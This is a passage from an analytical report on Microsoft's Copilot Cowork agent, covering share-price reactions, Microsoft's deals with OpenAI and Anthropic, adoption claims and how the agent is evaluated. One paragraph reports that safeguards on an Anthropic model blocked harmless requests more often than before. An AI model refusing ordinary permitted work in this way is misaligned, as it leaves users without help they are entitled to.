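Cowork also could do little for investors who were mainly worried about the cost of data centres. *Microsoft Plunges 10% on AI Spend Ramp* (Asuncion, 2026), updated on launch day, described them as "growing terrified" of the spending needed to stay ahead in AI. An agent that runs for hours adds to demand for computing power.

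The share price shows no sign that the launch won investors over. On 30 March, the day Frontier customers got Cowork, Microsoft closed at $358.96, about 12% lower than on 9 March. *Stock Market Today, March 30* linked that day's rise to Copilot's expansion and new AI products, but the rise was only 0.61%, or about two dollars a share.

Microsoft also did no better than its industry. The S&P 500 software index fell by more than 26% from late January to its lowest point in April, and Microsoft's shares fell by about 25% between 28 January and 30 March. The two figures are not independent, since Microsoft has a large weight in the index, but its shares should have done better than the index if investors had thought Cowork would help it escape the industry's troubles.

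Analysts hadn't changed their view by early April either. CNBC's *Microsoft executive touts Copilot sales traction as AI anxiety weighs on stock* reported that Judson Althoff had told employees that Microsoft met a big target for Copilot in the first three months of the year. Analysts thought it was still early for the product.

### Software shares since April

Software shares began to recover in earnest in late June. Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that on 6 October the software index reached its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5% for the year, after its best quarter since 2020. A week later, Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, put one software fund's gain since April at 41%. A gain of that size is less impressive than it sounds, because shares that have fallen 26% must rise 35% to return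 to their starting price.

Jose attributes the late-June rise in software shares to strong results from companies including Salesforce and ServiceNow, and to partnerships between software companies and AI labs. Copilot Cowork, which had become generally available shortly before, is one such partnership, but Jose does not single it out. Analysts expected the industry's earnings to grow by 20.6% in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8% at the end of March.

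Some strategists concluded that investors had panicked. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial called AI "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies. The evidence so far supports that view for 2026. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software.

The fear also kept coming back. Shares in Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, fell 12% on 26 August over worries about AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives*. Microsoft's shares fell again in November over the same worries.

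On 10 November, Anthropic launched Claude Sheets, a program in which teams can edit spreadsheets together with Claude, and Microsoft's shares fell 2.2%. International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) explains that this was more of a threat than earlier tools because people could now finish their drafts in Claude. Until then, they had often moved them into another program, which for spreadsheets was usually Excel. In February, investors had worried about an agent coming between Microsoft and its customers, and they were still worried eight months after Copilot Cowork's launch.

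Microsoft's share price has recovered a good deal since March, with sharp falls in recent weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Microsoft's share price | What had just happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 January | About $482 | Last close before investors saw the quarterly results |
| 29 January | $433.50 | Results showed record AI spending and slower cloud growth |
| 9 March | About $409 | Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork |
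| 30 March | $358.96 | Cowork reached Frontier customers |
| 20 November | $484.52 | Selloff over spending on AI infrastructure |
| 25 November, morning | $479.21 | Another AI selloff, with tariff and inflation news |
| 4 December, midday | $452.54 | Report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets |

On 4 December the shares were 11% higher than on the day of the Cowork announcement and 6% lower than before the January results. Neither change shows whether Cowork succeeded or failed.

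International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Slides Over 3% As AI Rout, Tariff Threats And Inflation* (2026) links the fall on the morning of 25 November to doubts about AI spending, competition from Anthropic, expected tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates. Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, fell 5.7% the same morning. If investors had been selling Microsoft because they expected Anthropic to take its customers, Anthropic's shares should have held up better.

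The fall in Microsoft's shares on 4 December had even less to do with office software. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026) attributes it to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and supplies much of its computing power.

Investors can sometimes isolate the effect of one piece of news on a share price, as they more or less could with Thomson Reuters on 3 February. The news has to be a surprise, arrive at a known time and affect some companies much more than others. Copilot Cowork doesn't meet these conditions well, because Microsoft released it in stages over three months, changed what it charged along the way, and sells it alongside a cloud business that matters far more to the shares. Even if Cowork had been very successful,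 Microsoft's share price might not have shown it.

Salesforce's December results left the argument over software unsettled. The company reported record quarterly revenue of $11.6 billion, up 13%, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). About $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data company it had bought, and without it growth would have been around 8%. Salesforce forecast growth of 8 to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares dropped sharply. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, blames the forecast. The pessimists of February would expect slower growth, but a large, mature software company can also slow down for reasons unrelated to agents.

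## Why did Microsoft turn to Anthropic, and where does that leave OpenAI?

Microsoft began paying for Claude in its office software in 2025, mainly because Claude was better than OpenAI's models at spreadsheets and slides. Around the same time, Microsoft and OpenAI started to give up the exclusive rights in their partnership. OpenAI is still by far the larger partner, and Microsoft's revenue from it has kept growing.

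### How Copilot came to depend on OpenAI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By the end of 2025, it had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it has committed in total, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2026). The partnership gave Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's models, and other companies that wanted them from a cloud provider had to use Azure. Microsoft therefore built Copilot on these models, which it could use at no extra charge. That made it hard to justify paying a second supplier.

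Microsoft and OpenAI began to quarrel after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) describes four disputes. OpenAI kept asking for more computing power, and Microsoft thought OpenAI was slow to share the technology it owed under their contract. Both were selling AI to the same large companies. They also disagreed about how much of the new company Microsoft should own when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

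In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Nadella only minutes before announcing it. Altman was back within five days, but the episode had shaken Nadella, people familiar with his thinking told Kahn. Microsoft's most important AI supplier had nearly collapsed, and Microsoft had no equivalent model of its own.

Four months later, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and the technical staff of his start-up, Inflection, in a $650 million deal. Suleyman's job included building models as insurance against OpenAI. But the contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from training models above a certain size, so for a time his team could build only small ones. The first general-purpose language model it tested in public, in August 2025, ranked well down the leaderboards, and Microsoft never released it widely.

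### The October 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI formalizes path to for-profit recapitalization, updates partnership with Microsoft*.

Several of the new terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* describes as AI that outperforms humans at most economically useful tasks. Until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would stay exclusive and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Developers would also have to use Azure to access OpenAI's API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own software.

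In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing business before other cloud companies could.

The agreement also gave Microsoft more freedom to build its own models. If it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, there was still a limit on the computing power it could use, but that limit was far above what the leading models of the time had needed. Suleyman told Kahn that Microsoft could finally build large models but would need two to three years to catch up with the top laboratories.

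### The April 2026 amendment

The October terms lasted six months. They let OpenAI rent servers from anyone but still restricted where it could sell its models. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a deal that tested that restriction. Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of agents (unrelated to Microsoft's Frontier program). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times Microsoft's total commitment. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

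On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement, and OpenAI (2026) published the same terms:

| Term | October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only through Azure until AGI, except to US national security customers | Any cloud, with products normally appearing first on Azure |
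| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | No revenue share |

OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), although Ammon News noted in January that neither company had confirmed the figure. At that rate, Microsoft would get $4 from a $20 ChatGPT subscription.

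Microsoft gave up exclusivity, which the Amazon deal suggested it was already struggling to enforce. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share and no longer risked losing its own share of OpenAI's revenue if a panel declared that AGI had been reached. But OpenAI's payments will now end early if they reach the cap, and the announcement didn't disclose the cap, so outsiders can't tell who got the better deal. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

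As of early December, the companies do not appear to have amended the agreement again. But OpenAI became a Microsoft subprocessor in July, so it now runs some of Copilot's models itself.

### Microsoft's agreements with Anthropic

Microsoft first offered Claude to programmers. It announced in 2024 that GitHub Copilot would include models from Anthropic and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Turns to Anthropic in Shift From OpenAI Relationship*.

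The office products followed after a difficult summer. The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* reports that in 2025 customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for better models. According to Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, Microsoft's commercial chief, Judson Althoff, objected to the price, and Lamanna won Nadella over with demonstrations. Claude was better at mathematics in Excel and made better-looking slides. Lamanna later said the idea had been "heresy" at the time.

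In September 2025, Microsoft added Claude to Copilot Studio and to Researcher, Copilot's agent for long research questions. Microsoft paid to use Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* explains. Anthropic and Amazon were both rivals of Microsoft, which could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost.

Two months later, the companies signed a larger deal that included Nvidia. Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure. By then, Claude was also available in Excel and Foundry, according to NPI Financial.

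Microsoft has bought much more from Anthropic since then. The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers*, written after the November deal, put Microsoft's spending on Claude at nearly $500 million a year. By October 2026, Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot alone, according to Parekh. Copilot Cowork probably accounts for some of the increase, but neither report gives a breakdown.

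The two companies have also connected their products more closely. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* that Claude became generally available on Azure in June, running on Nvidia's chips. In November, Lamanna promised to move Claude's processing for European Copilot customers inside the EU Data Boundary.

These are the main payments between the three companies:

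| Who pays | Who receives | What for | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Investment | $13 billion committed |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Azure services | $250 billion added in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Share of revenue until 2030 | Reportedly 20%, up to a cap |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Investment | Up to $5 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Claude in Copilot | More than $2 billion a year |
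| Anthropic | Microsoft | Azure services | $30 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to spend far more on Azure than Microsoft has committed to invest in them. But Microsoft has to build and run data centres to earn that money, so the commitments are not profit.

### Why Microsoft chose Claude

The quality of Claude's work is the best explanation for the first purchase. Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models at no extra charge, but it chose to pay for Claude despite its commercial chief's objection. That choice is stronger evidence of Claude's quality than praise in a product announcement, though the story of the demonstrations reflects well on Lamanna, who is quoted in it.

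Parekh reports that OpenAI's models had caught up with Claude by October 2026, so Lamanna was having Copilot rely more on OpenAI for "agent mode", which does longer tasks inside the Office applications. Microsoft pays OpenAI nothing extra for that use, although it still needs chips and electricity to run the models. When quality is comparable, it has an obvious reason to prefer them to models it must pay a supplier to use.

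Anthropic's head start with office agents explains Copilot Cowork better than it explains Microsoft's original decision to put Claude into Copilot in September 2025, before Claude Cowork existed. Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Cowork. Jacob Andreou, who leads the design of Copilot, told Kahn that his teams had built Copilot Cowork "in a matter of weeks", which would have been much harder without Anthropic's harness.

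The two decisions are linked because Claude is suited to long tasks. In June, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella credited Anthropic with changing programming through a new model and a loop in which an agent keeps working, whereas GitHub Copilot, he said, had started by completing lines of code. Cowork applies the same kind of loop to office work.

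Microsoft also had reasons to avoid depending on one supplier. Lamanna warned against building Copilot around "model monogamy", because the software would depend on one model's behaviour. For example, if Microsoft's instructions for making slides assume that a model always returns a heading followed by three short points, the software could produce a broken slide when another model returns a table. Engineers who test with two models from the start are more likely to find such assumptions while they are easy to fix.

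Microsoft may also have wanted bargaining power over OpenAI, but this is harder to establish. According to The Decoder, it was probably part of the reason, and the timing fits, because Microsoft added Claude to Copilot a month before it completed months of negotiations with OpenAI. But this is an inference, and Lamanna, Spataro and Nadella have given other reasons in public. Bargaining also can't explain why Microsoft was spending so much more on Claude by October 2026, six months after it settled the main terms with OpenAI.

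Spataro said customers wanted a platform that spared them from switching suppliers each time a different company's model took the lead. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," he told Kahn in March. The argument did not yet apply to Cowork, which ran only on Claude until June.

Many customers probably care more about good results than about choosing a model. Parekh reports that most Office users leave the choice to Auto. Berry expects the choice to matter less as models become more alike. He also points out that customers may become less dependent on one model but more dependent on Microsoft's platform. The Washington Examiner's *Copilot is the new Internet Explorer* makes the same criticism more harshly. The criticism has merit, because changing models is much easier than leaving Microsoft 365.

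Having two suppliers also lets Microsoft use one model to check another. Researcher has a mode called Critique, in which Claude reviews the work of an OpenAI model. Even if neither model is better overall, a second company's model may catch mistakes that the first tends to repeat.

Microsoft had already put Claude in GitHub Copilot and Researcher before it and OpenAI revised their partnership in October. The old contract restricted the models Microsoft could build, but evidently did not stop it from buying Anthropic's. Kahn's May article credits the revised partnership with allowing Microsoft to embrace Anthropic, but that is true of the November investment at most.

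### Is the relationship with OpenAI cooling?

Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership is less exclusive than it was. OpenAI can sell through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft launched one of its most important products of 2026 using technology from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. OpenAI's Frontier platform also competes with Microsoft's tools for managing agents.

Microsoft is also trying to become self-sufficient in models before 2030. Its licence to OpenAI's technology ends in 2032. It released seven models of its own in June, and by July it was using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features in its apps, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026).

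Microsoft still depends partly on its partnership with OpenAI to develop those models, which are meant to make it more independent. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had built them from the ground up, but that some of their performance gains came from distillation at the end of training, in which one model learns from another's output. Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's technology for this.

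"Cooling" describes the finances even less well. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter (Prior, 2026). In the next quarter it recorded $10 billion. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts that at about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

The dependence is even greater within Microsoft's AI business. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. Published figures make that share plausible, since the $24.1 billion is 65% of the AI business's $37 billion annual run rate in March, although the two figures cover different periods.

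Microsoft's future revenue also depends on OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion of contracted revenue not yet earned, up from $392 billion three months earlier, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*. OpenAI accounted for 45% of the total, or about $281 billion, and its new $250 billion commitment was larger than the whole increase.

This is in tension with Nadella's stated policy. In June, he said it had been "clear as day" that Microsoft should not give all its computing capacity to one customer, and that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to build more of their own data centres over time. Microsoft has turned down some of OpenAI's business for this reason, but OpenAI still makes up 45% of the backlog and can do Microsoft a lot of damage. It owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, about as much as Microsoft earned from it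 in an average quarter that year. If OpenAI's growth stalls, as reports in early December suggested it might have, Microsoft could lose on both its contracts and its 27% stake in the company.

OpenAI has regained some ground in Microsoft's products. Nadella called it a "premier partner" in June and said the version of Cowork he used was already "mostly defaulted GPT". Customers have since gained access to GPT models in Cowork too. Agent mode has also moved back towards OpenAI.

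OpenAI is no longer the only supplier of Copilot's models, but it remains one of Microsoft's two main model suppliers and is its largest known AI customer. Their relationship now resembles an ordinary one between big technology companies, which buy from each other, compete, and sign contracts with each other's rivals. Nadella compared it to Microsoft's history with SAP, which used Microsoft's database software while both companies went on to do other things.

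### Anthropic as supplier and rival

Anthropic sells Claude to Microsoft and also offers its own agents to Microsoft's customers. A company can buy Copilot Cowork, in which case Microsoft may pay Anthropic for the Claude models it uses. Or it can buy Claude Cowork from Anthropic and connect it to Microsoft 365. Anthropic sets the price and deals with the customer directly only in the second case.

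Anthropic can risk competing with Microsoft because it does not depend heavily on Copilot for revenue. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions* (Tolomia, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $30 billion in July. Even at the October rate of about $2 billion a year, Copilot would account for only around 7% of that revenue. Losing Microsoft's business would hurt Anthropic, but probably less than giving up direct sales to office workers.

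Microsoft also profits from some of Anthropic's success. Its salespeople can count Claude sales on Azure towards their targets, which The Decoder calls unusual for another company's product. When a customer uses Claude through Azure to build its own agent, Microsoft gets some revenue even if that agent does work Copilot could have done. Microsoft may also gain from its investment in Anthropic. These gains soften the competition between the two companies, but Microsoft would still rather have the customer in its own software.

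Open friction had emerged by the summer. In June, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic retained the data. Anthropic also temporarily cut off access to Fable to comply with a US export-control directive. It restored the model on 1 July with safeguards that blocked harmless requests slightly more often than before. The interruption probably affected some Frontier customers who used Fable in Cowork.

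Two weeks later, Nadella complained about the safeguards to the engineers who build Copilot. He asked when a creation tool had last been "so editorially controlled", according to remarks that CNBC obtained and Tolomia reports. His frustration is understandable, because a user whose task fails in Copilot is likely to blame Microsoft even if Anthropic's model refused the request. But Anthropic had imposed the safeguards on a powerful model after a government directive, and had acknowledged that they caught too many harmless requests.

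Nadella also told the engineers it made no economic sense for "only two companies", presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, to own the most valuable AI while everyone else rented it. He had predicted in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, a June interview with The Wall Street Journal, that the public would not tolerate a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". His argument is partly a sales pitch, since Microsoft wants companies to train their own models on its platform.

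Microsoft's broader bet is that models will become interchangeable, and that customers will pay most for the data, security controls and office software around them, which Microsoft already has. Althoff argues that large companies will not replace all of that each time a better model appears. The weakness, as Kahn notes, is that the model makers are starting to build the surrounding software too, including OpenAI's Frontier and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service.

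Tal Liani, an analyst at Bank of America, doubts that they can match Microsoft's full range. He thinks Copilot can succeed by being good enough and well priced as part of a bundle. Karl Keirstead of UBS is less confident, because Microsoft has not faced such innovative new rivals for more than a decade. Early evidence from the Office applications favours Microsoft, though it comes from Microsoft's own data. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported in November that Anthropic's features in Office looked less threatening than investors feared.

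Microsoft has also made Anthropic easier to replace in Cowork, which originally ran on Anthropic's harness. In June, when Stratechery asked whether the models in Cowork were interchangeable, Nadella said they were and that "we're using the same harness that we use in GitHub". This is the clearest evidence that Microsoft had moved Cowork, or at least the version Nadella was using, to its own harness.

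Nadella promised in the same interview that every Microsoft product would offer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. By December, Cowork offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Microsoft's own Cowork 1 had still not appeared. Until Microsoft has a strong model of its own in Cowork, it can reduce its Anthropic bill mainly by sending more work to OpenAI.

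## How well does it work, and who uses it?

Microsoft says that nearly 80% of the largest US companies use Cowork, but it has not said how many of their employees do. It has also described how it tests the agent's work, but has not published the results. Outsiders have published some useful accounts of using Cowork for their own tasks, though these cover too few tasks to give a success rate.

### What "80% of the Fortune 500" could mean

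At the general release in June, Microsoft said that more than half of the Fortune 500, the 500 US companies with the highest revenue, was using Cowork. In November, Microsoft put the share at nearly 80%, or almost 400 companies, and named AMD, Chevron and Lilly among the users.

Neither announcement explained what a company had to do to be counted. A bank with 50,000 employees might be counted after one of them used Cowork once. The 400 companies could therefore mean 400 users, if each company had one, or 200,000, if each had 500.

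The November figure covers the whole period "since general availability", so it could include a company that tried Cowork in July and then gave up. The June figure came from a free preview, before companies had to decide whether to pay for the agent. The November figure is better evidence of interest because companies kept joining after Microsoft started charging, but many of them may still have only a small pilot group.

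Microsoft also has an advantage because most large companies already buy its software. On its July results call, Microsoft said that over 90% of the Fortune 500 used GitHub for AI-powered development, and that nearly 90% used its tools for giving agents company data. A high share of the Fortune 500 is normal for a Microsoft product and is weak evidence of how popular Cowork is inside each company.

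On the same call, Nadella used a stricter measure for Copilot as a whole, defining "high usage" as monthly active usage above 80% across a customer's user base. The number of companies where Cowork exceeds 80% would be much more informative, although someone who opened it once a month would presumably still count as active.

The figures on paying customers are a little firmer. Nadella said in July that thousands of customers were already paying for Cowork and actively using it. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to the end of September. But credits also pay for other Copilot services, and fast growth was easy to achieve because billing for Cowork had only just begun. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected customers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly for office work than programmers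 had.

Microsoft also said in November that engagement with Cowork was approaching that of Teams and Outlook, but it didn't define engagement. If the term means how often existing users come back, engagement would be high at a company of 10,000 where 200 people use Cowork four days a week and the other 98% never use it. Almost everyone in an office uses Outlook, so the comparison makes Cowork sound more widespread than it may be.

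Satisfaction scores have a similar problem, because people who dislike Cowork can stop using it and may drop out of the surveys. Microsoft said in both June and November that Cowork's scores were among the highest of any Copilot product, but gave no numbers. For Copilot as a whole, Nadella said in July that satisfaction had doubled in three quarters, and in October that it had risen by nearly another 20%. If both figures use the same scale from 0 to 100, the score started at about 42 or lower, and that low starting point partly explains the large improvement.

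### Paid Copilot seats

Business users need a Copilot licence to use Cowork, so there can be no more of them than there are paid Copilot seats. Microsoft first published that number, 15 million, in January 2026. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) calculated that this was 3.33% of the 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats. Foley's *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (2026) notes that the figure excluded consumer subscriptions and Microsoft 365 customers who used Copilot Chat.

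The latest figure is from July:

| Results call in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 seats | Copilot's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 January | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| 29 July | Over 30 million | Up 6% on a year earlier | Roughly 6–7% |
| 28 October | No new figure | 470 million | About 6.4%, using July's Copilot figure |

The 470 million figure comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). Copilot's share in October was probably higher than 6.4%, because Microsoft had likely sold more seats since July. Even so, more than nine in ten Microsoft 365 seats probably had no Copilot licence, so their users had no access to Cowork at work.

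Microsoft added most of the new seats between April and June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Nadella. Since the total rose from 15 million to just over 30 million, Microsoft must have added roughly 5 million or fewer from January to March and about 10 million or more from April to June. Cowork, which reached Frontier customers on 30 March, may have helped, but so may other factors, such as the E7 bundle, which includes Copilot and went on sale in May. Nadella did not say how many E7 seats the 30 million included.

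Customers also seem to be buying more expensive subscriptions. In Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, revenue from Microsoft 365's commercial cloud business rose 17% in a year, while paid seats rose only about 5%, from 446 million to 470 million, so revenue per seat rose about 11%. Copilot and E7 probably explain some of this, but Microsoft also raised the price of E5 in July.

A company can pay for seats that few people use. HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats, for example, and Microsoft gets the licence fee for each one whether or not the employee opens Copilot. Activity figures would show how much people use it, but Microsoft mostly gives growth rates. In October, it said daily users had increased more than fivefold in a year, which could mean from 1 million to over 5 million or from 3 million to over 15 million.

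Counts of activity also don't always show people choosing to use the product. In July, Nadella said that Purview had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions. Three months earlier, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) had explained that many audit events are automatic, such as when Word summarizes a document. It accepted that a rising count indicated rising use, but said that comparison was impossible without a baseline.

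### How Microsoft tests Cowork

In the June application card, Microsoft lists task completion, response relevance and action accuracy as measures it designed for Cowork. It also uses four general measures of AI text, of which groundedness matters most here. The other three, coherence, fluency and similarity, measure how an answer reads or how close it is to a reference answer.

The sales manager's customer briefing shows what each of the main measures would catch, and what it could miss:

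| Measure | What it checks | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion | Cowork carried out every step of the request | The briefing exists, but it is too shallow to use |
| Action accuracy | Emails and invitations have the right recipients, content and details | The right people get an invitation to a meeting they didn't need |
| Groundedness | The sources support the statements | The source is last year's price list |
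| Response relevance | The result matches what the user meant | The briefing covers the right customer but has a wrong total |

An agent can score high on single actions but much lower on whole tasks. If Cowork gets 98% of its actions right and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 15-action task without a mistake only about 74% of the time. A score for Cowork is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures actions or finished tasks.

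Microsoft built its test sets from synthetic and public data to resemble the work people do in Microsoft 365, including writing documents and emails, scheduling, and tasks with many steps. It also checked whether Cowork gave consistent results across different versions of the same task. It counted a wrong recipient, an unsupported claim, a skipped step or an unfinished task as a poor result.

Another language model did much of the scoring, a method called LLM-as-judge. The judge gets the request, Cowork's result and a set of criteria, and rates the result. This makes it practical to test thousands of tasks each time Microsoft changes a model, which would be very expensive with human reviewers. But a judge can overrate a fluent answer or make the same mistake as the model it is rating. It also can't detect an outdated price unless the test includes the current one. Microsoft adjusted its methods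 to agree better with human judgements, but doesn't say how often the two agreed.

The card doesn't give any scores, the number of tasks, the results that would count as good enough, or a comparison with a person or another product. The measures are sensible, and it is useful to know that Microsoft checks for emails sent to the wrong people. But a customer can't tell from the card how often Cowork completes its tasks.

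Scores from June would be out of date anyway, because the card describes Cowork before Microsoft added subagents, event-driven tasks and OpenAI's models. Scores would be useful to customers only if Microsoft published them regularly and stated the model and date for each.

In its release announcement that month, Microsoft said Cowork was "designed to be more accurate" than other products. It gave five reasons, including Cowork's cloud hosting, its choice of models and its access to work data through Work IQ. Better access to data could well make the results more accurate, but the only measured comparison in the announcement was about cost.

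### Customers' examples

The June announcement also included three accounts from unnamed customers. An engineering team taught Cowork to edit the spreadsheets that control its batch jobs and to draw a new flow chart after every change. Another team used it to compare nearly 4,000 files from two versions of a product, a job Microsoft said would otherwise have taken weeks. A sales lead had it review a list of stalled deals, and Cowork ranked those at risk and identified the follow-up that had lapsed on each one, which reportedly cut a week of work to a morning.

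These uses are all plausible because they involve a lot of searching and comparing, which is tedious for people and fairly easy to divide into steps. But Microsoft chose the stories from many customers, and didn't say how anyone checked the results or how many mistakes they found.

Checking the results could take up much of the time saved. If Cowork got 1% of the 4,000 comparisons wrong, there would be 40 mistakes. Someone who checked 100 files at random would have a 37% chance of missing all of them, and would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is still far less work than comparing all 4,000 by hand, so Cowork could be well worth using here, but the team would need to include the checking time in its estimate.

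The best-known figure for time saved is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, not Cowork. Nadella said in July that NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial showed that it saved users an average of 43 minutes a day. Over 20 working days, that would be more than 14 hours for a licence with a list price of $30. The licence would be cheap even if the true saving were a quarter of that.

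Nadella did not explain how the trial measured the time saved. If staff estimated their own savings, they could easily have forgotten the minutes they spent correcting a summary. The result also doesn't carry over to Cowork, which is a different product from the Copilot chat that gives a clinician a quick summary. Cowork does longer tasks, such as preparing a sales manager's meeting, and charges for each one.

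### Accounts from outside Microsoft

Independent users have described tasks they gave to Cowork itself. Nopanen used it heavily for several weeks during the preview, for routine work and for drafting training sessions, and wrote in a blog post that it saved time every day. Cowork wrote the first draft of the post, which Nopanen then edited.

This is good evidence that an experienced user can get value from Cowork. Nopanen knew the subject well enough to spot a bad slide and had written a custom skill for the job. A new employee with the same draft might not notice what was wrong with it. Nopanen didn't count errors or compare the time taken with earlier sessions, so we can't tell from the account how much time Cowork saved.

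Nopanen's browser trials in August are closer to a test because the tasks are specific. Nopanen had Cowork build an agent, run it, and turn its output into a report and an email. The agent-building task failed on some repeat attempts, so a reviewer has to run the same request several times before saying that Cowork can do it.

Wilson's account of unusable slides and expensive failed tasks during the preview balances Nopanen's more favorable one. Both could easily be right. Wilson and Nopanen gave Cowork different work, at a time when Microsoft was changing the product every few weeks, and people differ in how much correction they will accept in a first draft. Neither account shows what happens when 1,000 ordinary employees use Cowork for their normal work.

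### Comparisons with Claude Cowork and between models

Claude Cowork is the most useful product to compare with Copilot Cowork, because the two started from the same technology. In a June cost test, Microsoft ran the same prompts on the same model in both products, but it reported only the cost. Quality results would have helped customers choose between them, because any difference would have come mainly from the harness and the access to data. If the cheaper runs left out relevant emails, for example, the comparison wouldn't show it.

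Petersen compared the two products' functions for handling skills, not the quality of their finished work. Accounts of separate tasks can't show which product does better work either. If one person praises a spreadsheet from Claude Cowork and another complains about slides from Copilot Cowork, the difference may come from the task, the files or each person's standards.

Tests of the models that Cowork offers are also only indirect evidence of how well Cowork works. Benchmarks of office tasks usually provide all the files the model needs. In Cowork, Work IQ has to find them first, and it may miss one, such as the right price list. Cowork can also do better than the model alone, for example when a skill includes the company's instructions for writing briefings. The same caution applies to Microsoft's own results. Nadella said in July that a Microsoft model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched the quality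 of GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel, but he was describing Copilot in Excel, where the user has already opened the right spreadsheet.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give both agents the same tasks and files. For the customer briefing, both would need the same emails, notes and price lists, which Claude Cowork would access through its Microsoft 365 connector. The testers would have to restore the files before each run, because an agent may edit or move them. They would also need to run each task several times and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which agent produced them.

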